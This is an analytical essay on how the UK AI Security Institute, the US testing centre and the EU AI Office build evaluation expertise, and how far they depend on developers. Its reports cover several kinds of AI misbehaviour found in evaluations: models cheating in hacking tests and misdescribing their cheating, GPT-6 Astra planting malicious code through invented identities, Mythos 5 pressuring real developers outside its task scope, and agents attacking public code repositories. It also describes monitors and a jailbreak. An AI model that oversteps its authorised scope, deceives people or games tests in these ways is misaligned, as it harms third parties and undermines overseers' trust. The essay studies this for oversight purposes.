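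Irving and Leung also work among people who run evaluations themselves, so neither is likely to be the institute's only gatekeeper. A former developer employee who joins a small office of lawyers probably would be the only gatekeeper there. If that person left, the lawyers could be left with test scripts they can't modify and a list of contacts at the developer.

Even a large group of recruits has blind spots. Senior staff who trained at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may understand those companies' methods better than a rival's and share some of the companies' assumptions about which risks are serious. Staff from GCHQ and the universities should partly offset this. The institute could check whether the recruits' skills have spread by asking a team to repeat a difficult evaluation while its designer is away, but it would be harder to check whether the recruits' assumptions have spread too.

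## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best available case for judging whether a public body can work closely with developers and still build its own expertise. It has tested models before their release since early 2024, does joint research with several developers and has a large enough budget to also work independently. Signs of its own expertise would be continued hiring, findings that developers had not reported and an ability to test models without developers' help.

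### Staff, money and tools

The government created a taskforce in 2023 that became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024, according to the progress reports on its blog. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

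The technical team has roughly tripled since May 2024, while developers were giving the institute more models to test and signing more research agreements with it. If this cooperation were crowding out in-house capacity, the team would be expected to shrink. Cooperation may not have caused the growth, though, because ministers decided to fund the institute in 2023, before it had received much from developers.

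The institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, but it can run a model there only if it has the model's weights. Developers of open-weight models publish them, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models, so the institute still depends on those companies for access.

The institute's software is good evidence of its skill, because other experts chose to use it. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for building, running and logging evaluations in detail. The institute reports that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutions have adopted it. In June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook, which staff could not have written from reading system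 cards alone. It explains how to run untrusted code safely, keep records of researchers' use of developers' models and host large open-weight models.

Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, has since founded an outside firm, Meridian Labs. The institute could lose some unwritten knowledge this way, though the code is public and more than 240 people have contributed to it.

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It summarised two years of this work in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The institute found that models completed more than 40 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. According to the UK government, the safeguards of every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Developers had published many results of their own by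 then, but the institute had tested several companies' models over two years, which allowed comparisons that no company's system card can provide.

### How the computing budget changes the result

Testers have to decide how much computing power a model may use before they stop it and record a failure. In March 2026 the institute and an outside firm, Irregular, found signs that the usual limits made models look less capable at hacking than they were. A larger study by the institute, *More compute, more capability*, measured how models' scores changed as their computing budgets increased.

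The study measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes successfully 80 percent of the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. The table shows the estimates for hacking tasks.

| Budget per task | One recent model | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

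Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

Computing was only one of the obstacles. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises at most in proportion to the time a person takes to do it. If tokens had been the only limit, a budget 20 times larger should have let the best models handle tasks at least 20 times as long, but their horizon rose only about sevenfold.

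The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or grew about sixfold a year. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 percent steeper. Applied to the earlier estimate, that would mean roughly seventeenfold growth a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but a government planning its defences would want to know which is closer to the truth.

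Developers already knew that extra computing raises scores. OpenAI had shown this for mathematics when it introduced o1 in 2024. The institute added a comparison across many models, which showed that newer models gain more from a large computing budget than older ones. Readers could not work this out from a developer's results for its own model at a budget the developer chose. The institute was also correcting a trend it had published itself, which takes more expertise than repeating a test.

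The result does not carry over to every risk. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The effect on biological weapons tests could therefore be smaller, and someone would have to measure it separately.

### Cheating in hacking tests

In July 2026 the institute reported that every model it had checked sometimes cheated in its hacking evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the scope of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the computer they were running on instead of the target.

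The institute used an AI monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions for cheating, after testing the monitor on examples that staff had found by hand. The Decoder reports that each model had 475 runs. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent. Among Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too wide to be chance, but the differences among the OpenAI models could be. The monitor probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

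AISI acknowledges that other researchers had already documented cheating. Its contribution was to apply the same definition and monitor to two companies' models. It also found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable, because even when asked directly, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

The institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of models' reasoning before they cheat. GPT-5.4's reasoning would have been the most useful to read, because that model had the highest cheating rate of the five studied.

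### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

The clearest conflict between the institute and a developer concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

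The institute had also tested Astra before its release, and found it worse than Sol at staying within scope. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe 100 test scenarios in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each, a model has to solve a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The instructions list the networks the model may attack, which do not include the public internet. The scenarios were simulated, and a second AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, made up the responses of the websites and people that the tested model tried to reach.

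Astra often decided to attack through the supply chain by planting malicious code in a public software project that the target used. It tried to deliver the code in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers and sometimes sent harmless contributions first to win their trust.

Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer instructions evidently help a lot, but the second result is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. In the same ten scenarios with the original instructions, Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. The only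 reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated that message as approval.

The 29 percent figure does not measure how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary use, because the institute designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block it. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which Souly and colleagues think could explain some of the attacks.

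OpenAI and the institute could both be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in routine coding and worse when it keeps failing at a difficult task. On 9 September OpenAI had added a caution to its card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. But an official who relied on the card's summary would have thought the new model was better at respecting limits, and would have had no reason to look for the circumstances in which it was worse.

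AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Until then, the public had OpenAI's comparison but not the institute's.

The institute and OpenAI largely agreed about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had announced that the model reached the Critical level in the company's safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute later built with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The network had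 no security team watching it, and a mistake in the institute's set-up gave the model a head start.

### When the institute's tests reached real people

A more serious failure had occurred in July 2026, when Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during the hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test the models' full capabilities.

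In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused. Agents also tried to persuade people to run harmful files. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside the task give a poor estimate of how often it would do so by itself.

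The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but AISI admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

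The institute had good reason to expect something like this. Its 21 July report on cheating described a model that was given an accidentally impossible task and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. In the July incident, too, mistakes in the instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its scope. In April, the institute had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the organisation by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

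The institute said it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, it had recognised and assimilated the relevant knowledge but was late to apply it. This is harder to excuse than not having the knowledge. Hiring more AI researchers might not have prevented the failure, because the institute needed someone whose job was to work out how each new finding affected the tests already running.

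Other expert testers made similar mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their own incidents in July.

The institute stopped allowing open internet access by default and began building monitors that can block an agent during a test. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

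In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advised testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to believe it is in a simulation.

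That advice affects how to read the Astra result, because without it some of Astra's attacks might look like harmless play in an obvious simulation. Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident the same day. An outsider who hadn't run the tests probably couldn't have challenged Anthropic's interpretation in such detail.

An agency that only reads system cards would not have put a software maintainer at risk, but it also would not have learned how these models behave. Testing dangerous abilities in-house requires security engineers and constant monitoring as well as AI researchers, and smaller agencies should budget for them before they copy the institute. The incident also gives developers a fair reason to set conditions on outside tests.

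### Access that a developer can withhold

The institute has no legal power to demand a model or block a release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. Anthropic limits which organisations can use its Mythos models, so the institute could not buy access as an ordinary customer. By the definition of dependence used here, the institute depended on Anthropic for any judgement of that model.

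The release came about a month after the institute published its account of what Mythos 5 did in July. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have withheld access in response to criticism, but any penalty seems not to have lasted, since Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. The episode shows that a company can release a model without the institute testing it first and face no legal consequences.

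At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute the access it needed. It called on the next government to name any that had refused.

Developers also decide who else takes part and on what terms. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would work with relevant government agencies and selected safety organisations, and would recommend security controls for their riskier tests. The institute can switch off a company's filters only because the company treats it as a trusted partner. Without that trust, the institute could still test the public version of a model, but it would be measuring the model and its filters together.

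The institute can download and run open-weight models without anyone's consent. In July 2026, it and the American testing centre assessed the hacking ability of one such model, Kimi K3. The institute also found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap roughly indicates what the institute would lose if every closed developer stopped cooperating. It could still learn what the closed models had been able to do, but about half a year late, which would be useful for research but too late to influence a release.

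The institute also uses outside contractors, though it relies on them less than on developers. Irregular helped with the first computing-budget study, and the security firm Gray Swan worked with the institute on a large test of AI agents. In the Astra study, the institute relied on one developer's model, Anthropic's Opus 5, to test another's. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model, the institute would have had to find a substitute and check that the simulations were still realistic.

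### Whether cooperation softens its judgement

Beaumont says developers are willing to cooperate because the institute's evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. Developers also benefit in practice, since joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards that the companies could then fix. On this view, an institute earns access by finding faults and would gain nothing by being lenient.

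The argument is convincing for faults that a company wants to know about, but weaker for findings that could delay a release or embarrass the company. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute, and its partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications. Researchers who plan to publish with a company have some reason to be tactful towards it, even if nobody asks them to be.

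The institute's publications show little sign that it softens its criticism of developers. Within two months in 2026, it reported that Anthropic's model had tried to deceive real people and that OpenAI's new model was worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether better training explains why newer models behaved better.

Any softening would more likely show in what the institute leaves unpublished. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but only three posts on its blog were mainly about tests of named commercial models. They covered OpenAI's o1, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a group of three later Claude models. Some other results went into the Trends Report or research papers, and the institute has good reason to keep a few secret, such as a working method for getting past a biological safeguard. Still,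 outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable findings the institute shared with companies but did not publish.

The institute published much more in 2026, including separate reports on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two Astra models. I think the evidence suggests that cooperation with developers has built the institute's expertise without much softening of what it publishes. We can learn little from the same evidence about whether the institute delays or drops findings, and this is still worth investigating because its report on Astra came out 25 days after Astra's release.

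### The promised law and the regulators

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and repeated the aim more cautiously in the King's Speech that July. More than two years later, after the incidents of 2026, eWeek reported that ministers were still only considering a legal requirement to test models before release.

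A duty to submit models would have prevented the gap over Mythos 5.1. It would do less to protect the informal cooperation that gives the institute what it calls privileged access to companies' development approaches. A developer that faces compulsory tests might hand over the model and stop explaining how it was made. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving a separate regulator the power to compel access and keeping the institute as its technical adviser, although developers would soon notice if their candid remarks to the institute reached the regulator.

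Britain currently has no regulator for frontier AI. Existing regulators apply laws in areas such as data protection, online safety and financial services, and none of them licenses new models. The UK government says the institute's findings inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, but its description omits the bodies that enforce British law. Those bodies can read the Trends Report and use Inspect, but a data protection lawyer would need help to turn a finding about supply-chain attacks into a question for OpenAI.

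In Zahra and George's terms, Britain has high potential capacity but much less realised capacity. When the institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside its scope, it could publish the result and discuss it with OpenAI, but no British authority could order the company to change the model. The European AI Office has that power over models on the European market, but can use it only if its staff know enough to judge the institute's evidence and defend it against OpenAI's.

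## The United States testing centre and the European AI Office

The American testing centre employs people who can judge AI models, but it has no power over the companies that build them. In 2026 the White House also reduced the centre's role inside the government. The European AI Office has the legal power that the American and British bodies lack, but outsiders can't yet tell whether its staff know enough to use that power against a developer that disputes their findings.

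### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the American centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that in 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

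The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it adds half of a $10 million government loan to the American figure. The loan was for the 2025 and 2026 budget years and so ran until September 2026.

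IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. It put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. In August 2026, Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the centre had roughly 30 staff, a third as many as its British counterpart. At IFP's rate, they would cost about $10.5 million a year, which is more than the centre's budget even before computing costs. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed in April how well models could hack.

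NIST's shortage of money began before the current administration. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation that found budget constraints had left the agency understaffed in key areas of technology and many of its facilities in poor condition.

Despite its small size, CAISI has done tests that require expertise. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. The model's overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The British institute's estimate for GLM-5.2 was roughly the same, which is reassuring, although the two bodies share research and might share some mistakes.

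The centre's work on American models is harder to judge. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic released with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. The centre may have reported some in confidence, so this comparison is a weak measure of its skill.

### Restrictions on the centre in 2026

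On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and had renegotiated its agreements with them to fit the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the centre deleted the announcement. Gold reports that the White House had asked it to do so, saying the notice would conflict with an executive order the president planned to sign. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

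In June, officials directed the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its own plan, the administration had told the centre to study both.

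The GLM-5.2 assessment and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), both on Chinese models, still came out after the pause began. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The centre also lost senior people. Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns as director, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but had not found a permanent one by November. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was the centre's head of AI safety when Transformer described it in the summer. By late August, Gold was calling him its former senior technical adviser. His departure is a serious loss for an organisation of 30 people.

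In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre cannot act on its results itself, so it needs someone powerful to read them. But if it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its original findings with what the White House chooses to repeat.

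### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to AI models (Executive Order 14409). The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which develop the classified hacking tests and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director applies that standard after consulting other officials.

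A developer that takes part can ask the government about a model while still building it. If the model qualifies, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not mention the testing centre. It only requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST.

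Keeping hacking tests secret prevents developers from training their models on them and attackers from learning from them. The NSA also has knowledge of real attacks that a civilian agency would struggle to obtain. Gold reports that some officials therefore want to route testing through the NSA, while others say that only the centre has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

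Under the order, the NSA helps write the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, with no outside validation, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. An error in the tests could therefore last a long time. For example, the British institute's tests showed that a small computing budget makes models look much less capable at hacking. If the NSA set its budget too low, it would underestimate every model in the same way. Outside experts could spot this error if the method were published, but it is classified.

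The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets, and that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers stay out or 30 days is too short to find a risk. The administration has also cut the staff of CISA, one of the three lead agencies, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

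### What the action against Anthropic's models rested on

Ten days after signing an order stating that it imposed no licensing requirement, the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way past those safeguards (a jailbreak) and reported it to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter.

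The Decoder reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Late on the afternoon of 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

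On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again with restricted access. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The government has disclosed little of its technical case. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, and the demonstration the company reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

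Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but outside experts supported its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official anonymously defended the controls as a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic, which explains why the government used such a blunt measure but not what made the model dangerous.

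Both sides seem to have accepted that Amazon's method produced answers, but they disagreed about whether those answers made an attacker more capable than the models already on sale did. A test team could have measured this by giving a jailbroken Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same software with known flaws and counting the serious flaws each model found and could exploit. If the two had performed alike, withdrawing only Fable 5 would have done little to stop attackers. If Fable 5 had performed much better, the government would have had a case it could defend, at least to members of Congress with security clearance.

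The government employed people who could do this. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Anthropic said the American government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, alongside the British institute and private organisations. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the controls had taken effect.

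The public record therefore shows that a company's report prompted the action, but not that any government team confirmed the danger beforehand. The government may hold classified evidence that would change this account. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

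The government relied on industry in an unusual way. It rejected the developer's own assurances but appears to have given great weight to warnings from other companies. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so it could have an interest in either helping or hurting Anthropic. An official without access to independent tests would have had to decide which company to believe.

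### The unpublished framework

The export controls made it harder for other developers to refuse the government's voluntary requests. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. No law obliged OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused a request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, by which time the Center for American Progress thought the arrangement amounted to licensing.

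On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the hacking tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests, and officials had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them. The companies being tested may therefore know more about the framework than the public does.

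The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A limit on sharing could help explain why Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute in September. But the company let the institute test Mythos 5.2 before its November release, so a complete ban seems unlikely.

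Secrecy about the tests is easier to justify than secrecy about the procedure. The government could publish who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a developer can challenge it without revealing any hacking tasks. Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own market, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

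### Why the American centre declined

The evidence does not fit well with the idea that developers' knowledge crowded out the centre's own expertise. If it had, staff would have tested less as companies supplied more information, and officials would have cut the centre's budget because company reports seemed sufficient. But the budget was small from the start, and the White House has asked for more money. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in the summer of 2026.

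Political decisions explain much more. The White House had the centre's announcement removed and kept the centre out of meetings, officials halted its reports, and the department replaced its new director within days. All of this could have happened without any decline in the staff's competence.

The centre had few resources of its own to rely on because its yearly budget stayed at $10 million when it added three companies to the two it already worked with. Its funding per developer fell from $5 million to $2 million, before allowing for the time it spends on Chinese models. A team in that position has to test fewer things or accept more of what developers tell it. The British institute also had more models to test, but it had the budget to hire more testers.

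OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. The company may have wanted a competent tester to vouch for its models, or a more predictable process than the one Anthropic had faced in June. With either motive, OpenAI might still object to a report that delayed a release. But its request is evidence against the idea that developers kept the centre short of resources to keep the government ignorant.

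Dependence on developers could have played an indirect part. Officials who can get a warning from Amazon or a briefing from OpenAI may feel less need for government testers, and so worry less when the centre loses influence. The June decision is consistent with this, but also with officials wanting to act fast and distrusting Anthropic. No evidence on the public record favours one explanation over the other.

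Dependence on developers looks more like a consequence of the centre's decline than a cause of it. A centre without a permanent director, public reports or enough money will find it harder to recruit, and the staff who remain will have less time to question developers. If that continues, the centre could reach lockout, and a larger budget would then have to make up for years of missed experience.

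Congress has considered ways to stop this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that budget rules allowed the committee to offer. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make it harder for a future White House to sideline the centre, though the first bill would not require anyone to act on the centre's findings.

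### The European AI Office's powers and staff

The European AI Office already has a legal mandate. It is part of the European Commission, which has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after developers' duties did, so the Office had that year to study companies' documents before it could penalise anyone.

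Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can request access through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

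A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission's rules allow the panel up to 60 members. An alert can start an evaluation even if the developer's paperwork looks complete, so people outside both the company and the Office's staff can raise concerns. But panel members need evidence to notice a problem, and outside academics rarely see unreleased models.

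The British and American bodies would lose access to a closed model if its developer withdrew consent, whereas the Office can require access. But the order in which the Office uses its powers under the Act may affect what its staff learn. If officials normally start with documents and test a model only when the documents are insufficient, most of them will spend their time reading, and Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that few will learn to run evaluations.

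In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, about four times as many as the American centre. The two figures measure different things, because the European total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. The number of staff who could design a hacking test must be much smaller.

The Commission has sought some of the missing expertise from contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including risk models and evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. The sum is close to the American centre's annual budget. Buying evaluations is a sensible way to start quickly, and contractors working for the Office can benefit from its legal right of access. But the Office's own staff must understand the results well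 enough to defend them against a developer's experts. International standards require the same of nuclear regulators that hire consultants.

Independent experts also helped draft the code of practice, alongside many other interested parties, according to LawAI. The Commission has said that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust". This saves work for a small technical staff, but gives more weight to the Model Reports in which companies assess themselves. If companies slant those reports the way the German banks slanted their risk estimates, the added trust will make the bias harder to detect.

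### What the Office hears about incidents

The Office's knowledge of accidents depends partly on how developers interpret the term "serious incident". Developers must report these incidents, but the Act defines the term for AI systems, meaning products built for a use, rather than for the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

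The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this definition poorly, because OpenAI's agents damaged nothing physical and lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, say that a serious cybersecurity breach also counts, but neither document binds the courts. LawAI finds the documents' broader reading persuasive because the reporting duty exists so that regulators learn about risks they can't otherwise see.

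The attack also exposed a gap in the Act's coverage of internal models. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible, and the Act applies most clearly to models on the European market. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. Sol's involvement gave the Office much stronger grounds for requiring a report. If only the internal model had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

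OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not the RubyGems incident. A company might also prefer to report incidents that the public already knows about.

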